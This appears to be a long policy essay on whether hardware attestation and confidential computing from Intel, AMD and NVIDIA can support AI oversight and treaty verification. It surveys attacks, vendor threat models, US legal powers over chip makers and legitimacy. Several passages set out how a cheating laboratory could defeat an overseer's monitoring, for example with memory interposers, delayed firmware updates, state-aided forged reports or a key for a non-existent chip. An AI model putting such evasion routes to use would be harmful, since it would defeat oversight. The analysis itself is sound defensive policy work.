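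Intel writes that fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors can store a cryptographic integrity check with the data, which helps against attacks like Battering RAM. The check detects altered data but not old data restored with its old check value, and DDRop could still replace a measurement when TDX's stronger mode was on.

The other reason is that data centres have locks and guards. Intel leaves it to customers to judge physical security, writing that relying parties "should understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting". This is reasonable for a company renting a server from a large cloud provider. The provider already controls who enters the building, and few customers would pay much more to protect themselves against its technicians.

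But the industry has also promoted confidential computing as protection from the provider. KU Leuven describes the products as designed to shield data "even from the cloud provider itself". ANSSI observes that commercial providers often present them as equivalent to running the software on one's own premises, which would require resistance to physical attack. At best, the products protect data from a provider's administrators, but not from anyone who can open the server's case.

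| Attacker | Do the vendors claim protection? | ANSSI's advice | Who it could be in AI oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another customer on the same machine | Yes | Turn on confidential virtual machines as an extra layer | Another customer of the laboratory's cloud provider |
| A malicious administrator | Yes, this is the main purpose | Attest all the software and harden it against the host | The laboratory's own engineers |
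| Someone with physical access | No | Use a provider one trusts, or one's own guarded hardware | A laboratory that owns its data centre |
| The manufacturer or its supply chain | No | Consider the whole supply chain for highly sensitive data | The chip maker, or a state that can coerce it |

A laboratory that owns its data centre belongs in both the second and third rows. ANSSI's advice for the third row does not help an overseer, because the laboratory being checked owns the hardware.

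AMD and Intel set the boundary before these attacks, so neither company moved it to avoid a repair. AMD cites a table in its technical paper on SEV-SNP, and Intel cites its 2021 publication. Still, the boundary does not fully determine what they repair.

An earlier attack, BadRAM, altered the small chip on a memory module that reports the module's size. The module then appeared larger than it was, and two addresses led to the same place in memory. AMD assigned the flaw a CVE with a severity of 5.3 out of 10 in *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, although its list of possible attackers included someone with physical access. AMD also advised customers to use memory modules that lock this chip and to follow good physical security practices, according to TechRadar's *AMD VM security tools can be bypassed*. Intel and AMD processors now check for duplicate addresses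 at start-up, but Battering RAM evaded the check by creating the duplicates afterward.

AMD went further in another case. *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) described a way to run unauthorised code on AMD's security processor and stated that the attack needed physical access and was outside the threat model. AMD released fixes anyway. On this small sample, AMD seems willing to fix even vulnerabilities that require physical access when it can do so in firmware. That is sensible engineering, but it means that "out of scope" is partly a judgement about the cost of a fix.

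### How a chip gains and loses trusted status

When firmware can fix a flaw, the chip maker has to release it and tell verifiers which versions are now good enough.

AMD does this by publishing version numbers. In May, AMD (2026) issued a table that lists, for each product, the repaired firmware, the date it went to server makers, and the "TCB Values for SNP Attestation". TCB stands for trusted computing base, the hardware, firmware and software that could break a system's security if they failed. The values are the version numbers that a verifier should look for in an attestation report. AMD leaves it to the verifier to reject machines with lower ones.

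Intel publishes its verdict as a signed list that gives each combination of versions a status, such as "UpToDate" or "OutOfDate". After a flaw, Intel releases new firmware and sets a date on which it will downgrade the old versions on the list. From that date, a verifier that follows the list rejects machines without the update. Until then, a machine with a known flaw can still have trusted status.

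The waiting period gives honest owners time to install the update. But in setting its length, Intel decides how much risk other people should accept, and it does so mainly with its ordinary customers in mind. An overseer might prefer a week of missing reports to several months of reports that a laboratory could forge.

AMD began repairing its security processor nine months before it published a bulletin about the flaw. It released the first fix, for its newest server line, on 10 November 2025, and fixes for older server lines in December. The bulletin followed on 11 August 2026. Owners who installed routine updates in the meantime were protected without knowing why. A laboratory that postponed its updates would have stayed vulnerable, and its overseer would have had no public reason to object.

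The bulletin also shows that a version number is not always enough to identify a repaired machine. For one generation, Milan, AMD noted that the update did not change the version number of the boot loader, an early piece of firmware. An overseer that relied on that number could not have told repaired Milan machines from unrepaired ones, even after the bulletin came out. It would have had to check a particular bit that repaired machines set in the platform information accompanying their reports.

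SGX.Fail, a 2022 study by Stephan van Schaik and colleagues, found that two commercial products that depended on SGX did not meet their original security goals. One was Secret Network, the blockchain mentioned earlier, which promises private transactions. The other was PowerDVD, which plays Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on PCs and uses SGX to enforce copy protection. The researchers thought the likely causes were Intel's long update timelines and a complicated process that owners had to carry out by hand. While updates spread, companies had to choose between rejecting every machine without the latest fix, which would have lost them honest users, and accepting those machines, which left them open to published attacks.

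The developers of Secret Network and PowerDVD could expect most users to want the update, but a laboratory that intends to cheat would rather keep the flawed version for as long as its overseer accepts it.

This procedure does not apply to an attack that the vendor does not intend to fix, because without new firmware there is no old version to give a lower rating. Chuang and colleagues extracted Intel's keys from machines that Intel rated as up to date, and the rating was correct in Intel's sense. An overseer who reads "UpToDate" as "resists all known attacks" is making an understandable mistake.

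### Retiring a product, and protecting a new one

The vendor also decides how long a mechanism lasts. In October 2026, Intel announced that its next generation of Xeon processors, Diamond Rapids, would be the last with SGX. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, Intel will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s and concentrate on TDX. Intel's reasons were that TDX is easier to deploy, because customers do not have to rewrite their programs, and that it expects demand to favour TDX; it did not mention SGX's security record.

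Several years' notice is generous by industry standards, but SGX came to Intel's mainstream servers only about five years before the announcement, and a treaty might need its verification methods to last for decades. If a treaty signed in 2027 named SGX as the required evidence, its members would have to agree on a replacement within a few years, on Intel's schedule.

TDX also has drawbacks as a substitute for SGX. ANSSI wrote in 2025 that products like SGX had more mature tools, and that some cloud services let customers control all the code in an enclave. For whole protected virtual machines, such as those TDX creates, it found that no cloud service let a customer verify every step of the start-up, because the provider supplies firmware that the customer often cannot review or replace. The retirement of SGX therefore pushes overseers towards TDX, which can hold a much larger AI workload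 but, on ANSSI's account, gives a less complete picture of the software inside.

Intel's Quoting Enclave, which signs TDX reports today, is an SGX enclave, so later processors will need another way to sign them. Tom's Hardware reports that Intel plans to improve TDX attestation but has given no dates.

AMD has meanwhile shown that a chip maker can protect against physical attacks if it sees a market. In November 2026, it announced tamper-resistant versions of some of its Versal chips, whose circuits customers can reconfigure. AMD bonds a second piece of silicon, full of sensors, to the back of the main one. If someone tampers with or removes this second piece, the chip will not start.

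Attackers target the back of a chip because silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, which lets them watch transistors switch or disturb them with a laser. In September 2026, AMD dismissed such an attack on an older family of reconfigurable chips as "outside the threat model" and advised worried customers to add their own protective enclosures or coatings, according to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*. Two months later, AMD was offering protection against such attacks as a product for defence, finance and critical infrastructure.

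This doesn't help overseers yet. AMD expects to supply samples only in the second half of 2027, and its threat model for server processors has not changed. Even if AMD added the sensors to servers, they would not detect an interposer on the wires to memory, because they guard the back of the chip. AMD also warns that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof" and that the protection covers only specified methods of attack. An overseer relying on these chips would need to see the list of those methods. AMD says the list is in the product documentation, but TechRadar found no public link to that documentation on the product page.

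The announcement weakens the idea that a threat model simply reflects what is technically possible. Researchers at Worcester Polytechnic Institute wrote in 2024 that such sensors work very well but are expensive and need a lot of customisation. AMD apparently decided enough customers would pay. Overseers are unlikely to buy many chips themselves, so they would probably have to persuade or require AI companies to ask for the protection.

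### Two government agencies' assessments

ANSSI's main finding is that confidential computing does not protect data against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. It recommends the technology as an additional layer of defence and tells users not to rely on it if they think their cloud provider may be hostile. It writes that protections have failed regularly over ten years, so users cannot fully trust them and should plan for the next failure.

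ANSSI also points out that nobody has formally certified these products for this use. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme, independent evaluators test a product against a written set of requirements. ANSSI has certified several TEEs under the scheme, but none that could run a remote customer's software and attest to it, and no set of requirements for that use existed when the agency wrote. To trust the manufacturer's part of the system, an overseer therefore has to rely on the vendor's documentation and on researchers who look for flaws, without the independent certificate that a regulator would normally ask for.

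Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre was more encouraging. In *Confidential computing* (2025), it saw no technical security reason to avoid the technology and recommended it for security-critical applications wherever it was feasible and affordable. It considered many of the known attacks theoretical.

Some of the difference comes from timing. The Swiss paper is dated 5 May 2025, several months before the interposer attacks, and it names side channels as the most relevant threat. ANSSI published on 1 October, the day after AMD replied to Battering RAM, and already treated key extraction by physical attack as a real possibility. The two agencies also had different customers in mind. The Swiss compared confidential computing with ordinary cloud services, where the provider can read everything, and it is clearly an improvement on those. ANSSI asked whether confidential computing would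 withstand a provider actively attacking it, which is much closer to the overseer's problem.

The NCSC acknowledges that customers now have to trust the chip maker. It says the chip maker and the cloud provider could in theory collude, but that this would be extremely hard and even harder to keep secret. That seems right when the concern is a cloud provider spying on a customer. It is less reassuring for AI oversight, because a dishonest laboratory does not need the chip maker's help if it can use an attack that the chip maker has declined to defend against.

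The Swiss paper also concludes that because the provider cannot access the data or alter the code, it is not responsible for a compromise. That conclusion has not held up well. Anyone who accepted it would have trouble assigning blame after an interposer attack, because the provider could cite the chip's design and the chip maker could cite its threat model.

SC Media reports that Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, also questions whether confidential computing can give a country control over its own data and systems (digital sovereignty).

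### An overseer that disagrees with the vendor

The cryptography does not force an overseer to accept a vendor's status. The attestation report contains version numbers, and ANSSI recommends that users check them themselves. An overseer could require a new version from the day the vendor releases it, without waiting for the vendor to downgrade the old one. It could also require AMD's platform information bit or refuse certain models. Intel suggests adding a kind of custody endorsement, in which owners identify the platform certificates they hold.

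An overseer can easily write a stricter policy than the manufacturer's, but it can be hard to defend. A rule requiring new firmware from the release date in AMD's bulletins would reject reports from laboratories still waiting for their server makers to pass the firmware on. These laboratories would probably appeal, and they could show that the manufacturer considered their machines up to date. The overseer would then need engineers who could explain why the manufacturer's judgement was not good enough. If the flaw was still secret, the overseer would usually not know about it and could not set the rule.

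An overseer might also want to be more lenient than the vendor. Intel might downgrade a version because one customer on a shared server could steal data from another. If a laboratory has its servers to itself and nothing on them is secret from its own staff, the flaw may not affect the overseer's evidence. In that case the overseer could accept the older version for a while, provided that its verifier returns the detailed status and not only pass or fail, and that the old signing keys still have valid certificates. It cannot make Intel keep producing SGX, however, and it cannot write its own firmware fix because the processor accepts only code that the manufacturer has signed.

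For attacks on memory, the overseer still has to choose between rejecting every affected hardware model, which for now would exclude most servers that AI companies use, and guarding the machines. The declared cluster of 20,000 GPUs in the earlier example would have 2,500 servers at eight GPUs each. An inspector who took 15 minutes to open and check each server would need 625 hours, or nearly 16 working weeks. Someone could install a DDRop interposer in one brief visit, so the overseer would also need seals or cameras to show that nobody had opened a case after the inspector left.

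## What governments can demand of the chip makers

An overseer cannot choose whose laws the chip makers obey. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all have their headquarters in Santa Clara, California. Although they are commercial companies, American courts and agencies have power over the people who hold their root keys and sign their firmware. An overseer in another country has to consider what a court or agency could make those people do.

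Some of the things a government might want from a chip maker have a firm basis in American law and a public history, and others have neither.

| Demand | Legal route in the United States | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Records about a customer | Subpoenas, warrants and, for some services, national security letters | Routine for technology companies |
| A secret key | A court order, or possibly a surveillance directive | One email company had to comply in 2013; no known case involving a chip maker |
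| A signature on special firmware | Contested | The FBI sought one from Apple in 2016 and gave up before an appeal |
| A refusal to supply a customer | Export controls | Frequent |
| Checks on where chips are | Export controls, and the Chip Security Act if Congress passes it | NVIDIA has announced checks for some foreign cloud companies |

### What American law allows

A national security letter is a written demand that the FBI can send without a judge's approval. It usually comes with a secrecy order, which the recipient can challenge in court. The main statute lets the FBI demand a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records from a telephone or internet company. It does not cover signing keys or the content of messages, and a firm that only makes processors is not a communications company. A letter might reach the account records of a hosted verifier such as Intel's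 Trust Authority, but it could not force Intel to forge an attestation report.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act goes further. It lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad and requires "electronic communication service providers" in the United States to give whatever help is needed, in secret. A special court reviews the general procedures but does not approve each target. The definition of a provider already covered telephone companies, internet and email services, and companies that store or process data for others. In 2024, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) added any other service provider with access to equipment that is or might be used to carry or store communications, except hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants.

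The definition neither names nor excludes chip makers. Intel can argue that selling a processor is not a service, and that it has no access to the server the processor ends up in. A government lawyer could answer that all three firms now run services connected to their chips. NVIDIA, for example, continuously receives data from monitoring software on some customers' servers. A chip maker that runs a hosted service to process customers' data might even fall under the older wording.

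The Justice Department told Congress in 2024 that it would apply the new wording only to the type of company whose court case had prompted the change. Press reports identified that company as a data centre operator. The promise does not bind later administrations, and there seems to be no public ruling about a chip maker. Congress also set Section 702 to expire in April 2026 unless renewed, so the text now in force may differ.

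Even on the broadest reading, Section 702 is a power to collect foreign intelligence. It might support a demand for a key that let an agency pose as a TEE and read what a foreign user sent. It is poorly suited to compelling a chip maker to help an American laboratory deceive a treaty body, because the deception would collect no intelligence. A government that wanted false reports would need some other legal basis, or a chip maker willing to help.

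### What governments have done

The best-known case of a government demanding a company's private key involves Lavabit, a small email service. In 2013, the FBI, apparently looking for Edward Snowden's messages, obtained an order for the key that protected the connections of all of Lavabit's roughly 400,000 customers. The owner first supplied the key as 11 pages of tiny print. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he produced a usable copy, and he then closed the service. In 2014, an appeals court upheld the penalty because he had not raised his objections earlier. It did not decide whether the government can demand such keys in general.

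An iPhone, like a processor, accepts only system software that its maker has signed. In 2016, a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write and sign a version that would remove the limit on passcode guesses on a dead attacker's phone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after it found another way into the phone. A magistrate judge in New York rejected a similar request that year. American law therefore has not settled whether a court can make a chip maker sign altered firmware.

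Governments have also worked through a manufacturer without going to court. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments. The *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF reported in 2020 that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines so that the agencies could read customers' messages. The CIA owned the company until 2018. Buying from a neutral country may therefore not solve the problem.

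Nobody has published evidence that a government obtained an attestation key or a root key from Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, or asked one of them to sign a false report. The idea that this has happened is conjecture, but it is reasonable because the firms hold secrets worth demanding, such as Intel's copies of its Root Provisioning Keys. Chip makers can limit what governments can demand by deleting secrets, but a chip maker cannot delete its root key while it still has certificates to issue.

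Governments already restrict chip makers' sales through export controls. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that in November the US Commerce Department started to require licences for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. NVIDIA stopped shipping to the four Asian countries as a result, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*.

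Congress is also considering controls on machines that customers already own. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that a bill called the Match Act would require companies such as ASML, the Dutch seller of chip-making equipment, to get American permission to service restricted tools. An earlier draft would have banned the servicing outright. Certificates and firmware updates are the chip makers' equivalent of servicing. If Washington restricted these in the same way, a foreign data centre would keep its chips but gradually lose the ability to use them for attestation.

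### Washington as a shareholder

In August 2025, the US government became one of Intel's largest shareholders by acquiring 433 million shares, just under 10% of the company, for $8.9 billion that earlier subsidy programmes had set aside for Intel. Intel announced that the government would have no board seat or special information rights and would vote with the board, with limited exceptions.

The shares therefore add nothing to Washington's legal powers over Intel and give it no way to order the company to sign anything. They do make it harder to describe Intel abroad as an independent third party, because a treaty body that checks American laboratories with Intel's keys would rely on a company that one of the treaty's members partly owns. On the other hand, the government would now lose money itself if a forged report came to light.

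### China's complaint

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed to comply with American export limits. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news report of the complaint. The regulator spoke of "serious security issues" and cited unnamed American AI experts, who had supposedly revealed that NVIDIA's chips could report their location and be shut down remotely.

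NVIDIA denied that its chips contained backdoors. Tom's Hardware reports that the company published its denial in English and Chinese and urged American lawmakers to abandon proposals for hardware features that track or disable chips. NVIDIA called such features a "gift to hackers and hostile actors".

Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute, because NVIDIA encrypts part of its firmware. Beijing also had a commercial reason to make Chinese companies nervous about American chips, since it wants them to buy domestic ones. But members of Congress had proposed tracking two months earlier, so Beijing did not invent the idea.

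Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* distinguishes location tracking from backdoors, which both sides tended to conflate. Locating a chip by the delay in its replies needs no backdoor. On Transformer's account, NVIDIA treats the two as one problem because both damage overseas customers' trust in the company. That is sensible for a company selling chips, but the two are different for an overseer, since a chip that answers a location query gives nobody the power to read its memory or turn it off.

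### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, made chip tracking a political issue. According to PC Gamer, its first version would have had the Commerce Department require a location check on every export-controlled chip, including some gaming cards. Exporters would have had to tell the department if anyone tampered with a chip or diverted it.

The later version, which a House committee passed in March 2026, is looser. As quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), it gives the department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad, "to the maximum extent practicable". The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, and periodic audits at the customer's site would count. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that periodic audits give a smuggler time to move things around, and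 that inspections should come at random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections can. The objection is sound and applies equally to the weekly attestation of a declared cluster.

Chip makers and politicians have argued mostly about feasibility. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA told him otherwise. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises his interview with MIT Technology Review, quotes him as saying that the company's representatives responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster added that they never put it in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

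His account is second-hand, but other evidence supports it. CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that backs the bill, quotes NVIDIA as calling location checks in software "technically feasible to develop", and says that prototypes already run on H100 chips. Reuters reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips across its data centres. Google's task is easier, though, because it owns both the buildings and the chips, so nobody in the system has much reason to fake an answer.

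Infobae notes that the bill would let the authorities find a diverted chip but not disable it. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require advanced processors to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. That would come close to the remote shutdown that China alleged in 2025, although Congress would have approved it in a public vote.

In early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to passing. Eastland reports that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The last lawmaker they needed was Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, who gave his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Both chambers still had to pass the final package.

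### The chip maker as the state's verifier

On 30 November 2026, before the vote, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neocloud" companies outside the United States, which specialise in renting out AI computing, to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool is meant to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. It already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

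Each server's owner installs a small open-source program on it. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes how the program reads data from the GPUs without changing anything on them and sends it to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the service combines these readings with communication delays to estimate where the equipment is. On NVIDIA's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it also checks the chips cryptographically, using NVIDIA's own Remote Attestation Service and reference values.

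In RFC 9334's terms, NVIDIA is the endorser, the reference value provider and the verifier, and the Commerce Department is the relying party. The server's owner runs the software but has no influence over the result. The auditor in the earlier example could at least have run its own verifier, but a Commerce official reading a Fleet Intelligence report depends on NVIDIA for every step except a visit to the building, and NVIDIA plans to make visits too.

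NVIDIA has a commercial interest in what the checks find, because each diverted chip strengthens the case for tighter limits on its sales. In an October 2026 statement quoted by Infobae, the company described the known diversion of American chips as insignificant, "a drop in the ocean" compared with China's existing capacity. It may be right, but a regulator would not normally let a company with that opinion and a commercial interest in the result count the diverted chips. The visits would be a better check if the department made some of them itself, unannounced.

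TecnoAndroid notes that NVIDIA has not yet given a start date for the scheme or explained how it will verify locations during an audit. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* adds that NVIDIA has announced no penalties for refusing. NVIDIA could withdraw support from a cloud company that refused, or stop selling to it, and a company that needs the next generation of chips would probably give in quickly. Martin quotes an executive at a server reseller with a hub in Malaysia who would adopt the tool at once if it helped customers get approved for GPUs. The executive also worried that the new export rules were "vilifying an entire region".

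NVIDIA can reasonably answer the charge that it has reversed itself since 2025. It objected then to hidden features in hardware, whereas Fleet Intelligence is visible software that customers install and can read. The Decoder reports that NVIDIA was already developing the tool under pressure from Congress and the White House while it denied Chinese claims about backdoors. Still, NVIDIA introduced the tool in 2025 as an optional aid to managing data centres, and within about a year it became compulsory for some foreign customers, before any law required it. People abroad who want to predict how the chip makers would behave under heavier pressure will probably study this episode more closely than the surveillance statutes.

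The same announcement created a "Global Intelligence/National Security" team to deal with American intelligence and security agencies. Large technology firms often have such contacts, and a company under investigation for smuggled chips has good reason to want them. Through these contacts, an agency could make a request without starting with a court order.

### European doubts

European governments are allies of the United States, and few expect Washington to fake evidence about an AI laboratory. They are asking whether a "sovereign" cloud, one that no foreign power controls, can run on American processors. Confidential computing, which looked like part of an answer, moves the customer's reliance from an American cloud company to an American chip maker.

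Sardar, who found the diversion attacks on attested connections, presented slides titled *Confidential Computing and Digital Sovereignty* (2026) at an IETF meeting in July. He wrote that "European sovereignty is broken" because the technology requires trust in chip makers outside Europe and leaves room for attacks on the supply chain. He considered American sovereignty broken too, since an attacker can relay a connection anywhere in the world, and concluded that only the attacker is sovereign at present. The slides were meant to recruit people for a research group and should be read as a pitch, but the claim about Europe is true of the products on sale.

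Sardar also listed the severity scores of recent flaws. The processor attacks that were scored got between 2.5 and 5.9 out of 10, and WireTap and TEE.fail received no catalogue entry. A flaw in attested connections, not specific to any one chip, got 7.5. A European agency that prioritizes repairs by score would put the chip makers' problems near the bottom, partly because of the chip makers' own ratings.

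heise's *BSI defines when a cloud is truly sovereign* describes several of the criteria for cloud autonomy that Germany's BSI set out in 2026. One set concerns whether a provider is subject to law from outside the EU. Another requires staff with access to the systems to be EU citizens living in the EU or, in the strictest version, in Germany. Providers must also be able to keep operating safely if they have to disconnect from a non-European parent, and must test this at least once a year. The criteria are not binding in themselves, but legislators and public buyers can adopt them.

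None of the criteria that heise describes concerns the processor, but the disconnection test can be applied to it too. If an American chip maker stopped serving a German data centre, the TEEs would go on working and the certificates already downloaded would last for years. But the lists of revoked certificates and the data on trusted status carry dates by which verifiers should fetch new copies. After those dates, the operator would have to accept old data or reject its own machines. It would also receive no fixes for new flaws. The service would keep running, but the evidence of its security would steadily weaken, and the BSI requires integrity and confidentiality to survive the disconnection.

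The BSI does not expect full independence soon. Its vice-president, Thomas Caspers, told heise that such services will not be able to run completely decoupled "for years to come". A European overseer of AI could likewise accept American chips as the best available, while recording what it would do if the supply of certificates stopped.

### A guarantor that answers to the other side

Dependence on the chip makers matters most between rivals. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit some kind of AI training, and each received attestation reports from the other's laboratories. China would be checking American laboratories through certificate chains that end at Intel and NVIDIA. It would worry more that the American government was helping a laboratory cheat than that a laboratory was deceiving the government, which would have its own reasons to catch the laboratory.

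A short calculation shows how much this suspicion costs. Let c be the probability, in China's estimate, that a laboratory is cheating with its government's help. Let q be the probability that such a laboratory can still send a valid report, because the government can obtain the chip maker's signature. An honest laboratory always sends a valid report. After receiving one, China should put the probability of cheating at

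cq / (cq + 1 − c)

If China starts at c = 20%, the result depends heavily on q.

| Chance that a state-backed cheat can send a valid report (q) | Probability of cheating after a valid report |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 100% | 20% |

If China is certain that Washington can get the signature, the report gives it no new information, and its estimate stays at 20%. A neutral observer who put q at 1% would find the same report very reassuring. More valid reports, even twenty thousand a week, would not bring their estimates together, because a chip maker that helped to forge one report would presumably help to forge them all.

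An American negotiator could reply that q is small. Forging reports for a laboratory would require several people in a private company to take part in a treaty violation and keep quiet, and any of them could go to a newspaper. This is a good argument, but a rival cannot check it and could cite the Crypto AG case against it. A government could also help a laboratory cheat without Intel's involvement by putting memory interposers in the laboratory's servers, so q is at least as high as the chance that a physical attack succeeds unnoticed.

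If a laboratory in China used American chips, Washington could have considerable confidence in the reports, and China would bear the risks. China would worry about spying and shutdown, as its regulator did in 2025. It could also be falsely accused, because a chip maker able to forge a report of an approved program could also forge one showing a forbidden program on a specific Chinese machine. China could deny the accusation, but the signature on the report would pass every check by other treaty members.

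| Laboratory | Chips | Who has to trust a guarantor under the other side's law | What they fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | American | China | False reports that hide cheating |
| Chinese | American | China | Spying, shutdown, false accusation |
| Chinese | Chinese | United States | False reports that hide cheating |
| American | Chinese | United States | Spying, shutdown, false accusation |

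Only the last of these arrangements is unlikely to arise. If both sides used American chips, China would carry the risk in both directions and would have little apparent reason to sign such a treaty. If each side used its own chips, both would face the same weakness, which is at least fair, but neither side's reports would be strong evidence against state-backed cheating. Those reports could still expose a laboratory that was deceiving both its own government and the treaty body.

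American policy may push other countries towards non-American chips. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, says that Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles in 1998, and that foreign manufacturers responded by building and advertising satellites without American parts. He expects the Chip Security Act and its accompanying bills to have the same effect on AI chips, and cites Huawei's shipments of 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. He opposes the bills, and export bans probably explain more of Huawei's growth than chip tracking does. But if he is right that buyers will move away from American chips, American inspectors would increasingly find Chinese processors in the laboratories they most wanted to check, and would have to decide whether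 to trust attestation certificates that depend on a company in Shenzhen.

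## Whether oversight resting on a private guarantor can be legitimate

Even if the American inspectors decide that the certificates from Shenzhen are probably accurate, they may object to relying on them, because neither they nor their government had any say in choosing the company that issues them. Chinese inspectors could object to Intel for the same reason, and so could a European regulator or an American voter. Their complaint is about legitimacy, which gives those subject to an arrangement good reason to accept its findings and decisions.

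*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane 2006) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it actually has that right. A survey could measure how many people hold this belief, but showing that the belief is correct requires an argument.

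On their account, people subject to a legitimate institution have "content-independent" reasons to go along with it. A club member who has agreed to follow the rules has a reason to follow even a rule she thinks is silly. An AI laboratory that believes a finding against it is mistaken should likewise have some reason to treat the finding as binding while it appeals. The overseer would be of little use if laboratories had reason to accept only the findings they agreed with.

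Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution can be legitimate without being fully just, because people disagree too much about justice to agree on an institution that meets that standard. But an institution can benefit everyone and still lack the right to rule. They also treat legitimacy as a matter of degree.

### Three tests

Their full standard includes respect for basic human rights and the continuing consent of democratic states. The tests of authorisation, accountability and the chance to contest cover most of what matters for a chip maker.

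Authorisation means that someone entitled to hand over the power did so. Jessica Green's *Rethinking Private Authority* distinguishes two ways in which companies and campaign groups come to make rules for others. Their authority is delegated when states transfer it to them, and entrepreneurial when they write rules and persuade others to adopt them. In The Regulatory Review, Green gives an example of each from climate policy. Under the Kyoto Protocol, states gave private firms the job of monitoring carbon offset projects. Two non-governmental organisations wrote the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of accounting standards, while states were still arguing, and it became the usual way for companies to measure their emissions.

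The chip makers' authority over attestation is entrepreneurial, meaning they acquired it without a state delegating it to them. Intel, for example, wrote its list of trusted versions for its customers, and no state asked it to write one for overseers of AI.

Buchanan and Keohane divide accountability into three elements: standards that the powerful party must meet, information that lets others judge whether it has met them, and sanctions if it has not. They add that it matters who can impose the sanctions. The World Bank, for example, has long been highly accountable to its largest donors, but this does little for the people its decisions affect.

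The chance to contest means that those affected can dispute both a particular finding and the terms of the arrangement. The idea is central to the work of the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that a person is unfree if someone else has unchecked power over her, even if that power is never used. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit compares theories that ground a state's legitimacy in its benefits, its merits or the will of its people, and concludes that only control by the people protects individuals from domination. In a lecture handout, Pettit (2024) lists the media, the courts and street protest as the ordinary means of contesting power. They work partly because people stand ready to use them. They also depend on freedom of information, so a laboratory cannot contest a chip maker's certificate if the chip maker alone holds the records.

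### The argument

These tests support an argument against resting oversight on a chip maker.

1. The overseer's finding depends on the vendor's conduct.
2. The vendor could falsify the finding, or let it become false, without anyone noticing.
3. Such a hold over public oversight is a form of public power.
4. Public power should pass the tests of authorisation, accountability and contest.
5. The chip makers do not pass them.

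Therefore, oversight is less legitimate to the extent that it rests on the chip makers.

The conclusion counts more strongly against attestation the more an overseer relies on it, but it does not rule out attestation entirely. Each premise is open to a serious objection, and anyone who rejects one premise can reject the conclusion.

### Evidence from elsewhere

An overseer usually has other evidence besides signed reports. It can visit the building, interview staff and try the laboratory's public products. If all of this evidence agrees with the reports, the finding may not depend on Intel.

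To see how far it depends, imagine taking the report away and asking whether the finding would stand. In the safety test, the compressed model scored 51.4% on a set of 500 general-knowledge questions. The auditor could put 500 similar questions to the version that the public uses. If that version has the same true rate of correct answers, the standard error of its score is

√(0.514 × 0.486 / 500) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

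so 95% of the time the score should fall within about 4.4 points of 51.4%. This would expose a company that had swapped in a much weaker or stronger model. It would probably miss one that had removed a safeguard on a single dangerous topic, and the company would see the questions, which the sealed test was meant to prevent.

Other findings would have little support if the chip maker could not be trusted. If an overseer reports that a declared cluster ran only approved software for three months, there is little outside evidence to check this against, since electricity use does not distinguish one kind of heavy computing from another. Some evidence that looks independent also comes from the chip maker. NVIDIA certifies the GPU's key, keeps the sales records and runs the tool that estimates where the GPU is. If it were misleading the overseer, the certificate, the records and the location estimate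 could all support the same false account.

An overseer can therefore reduce its dependence on the vendor by gathering independent evidence, which weakens the first premise.

### The chip that does not exist

If Intel issued a certificate for one processor that it never made, a laboratory could use the matching key on an ordinary PC to answer the overseer's weekly challenges. The reports would describe a server running the approved program while the real server trained something else. An inspector would find the right number of servers in the building, and could discover the mismatch only by making each one sign a challenge on the spot.

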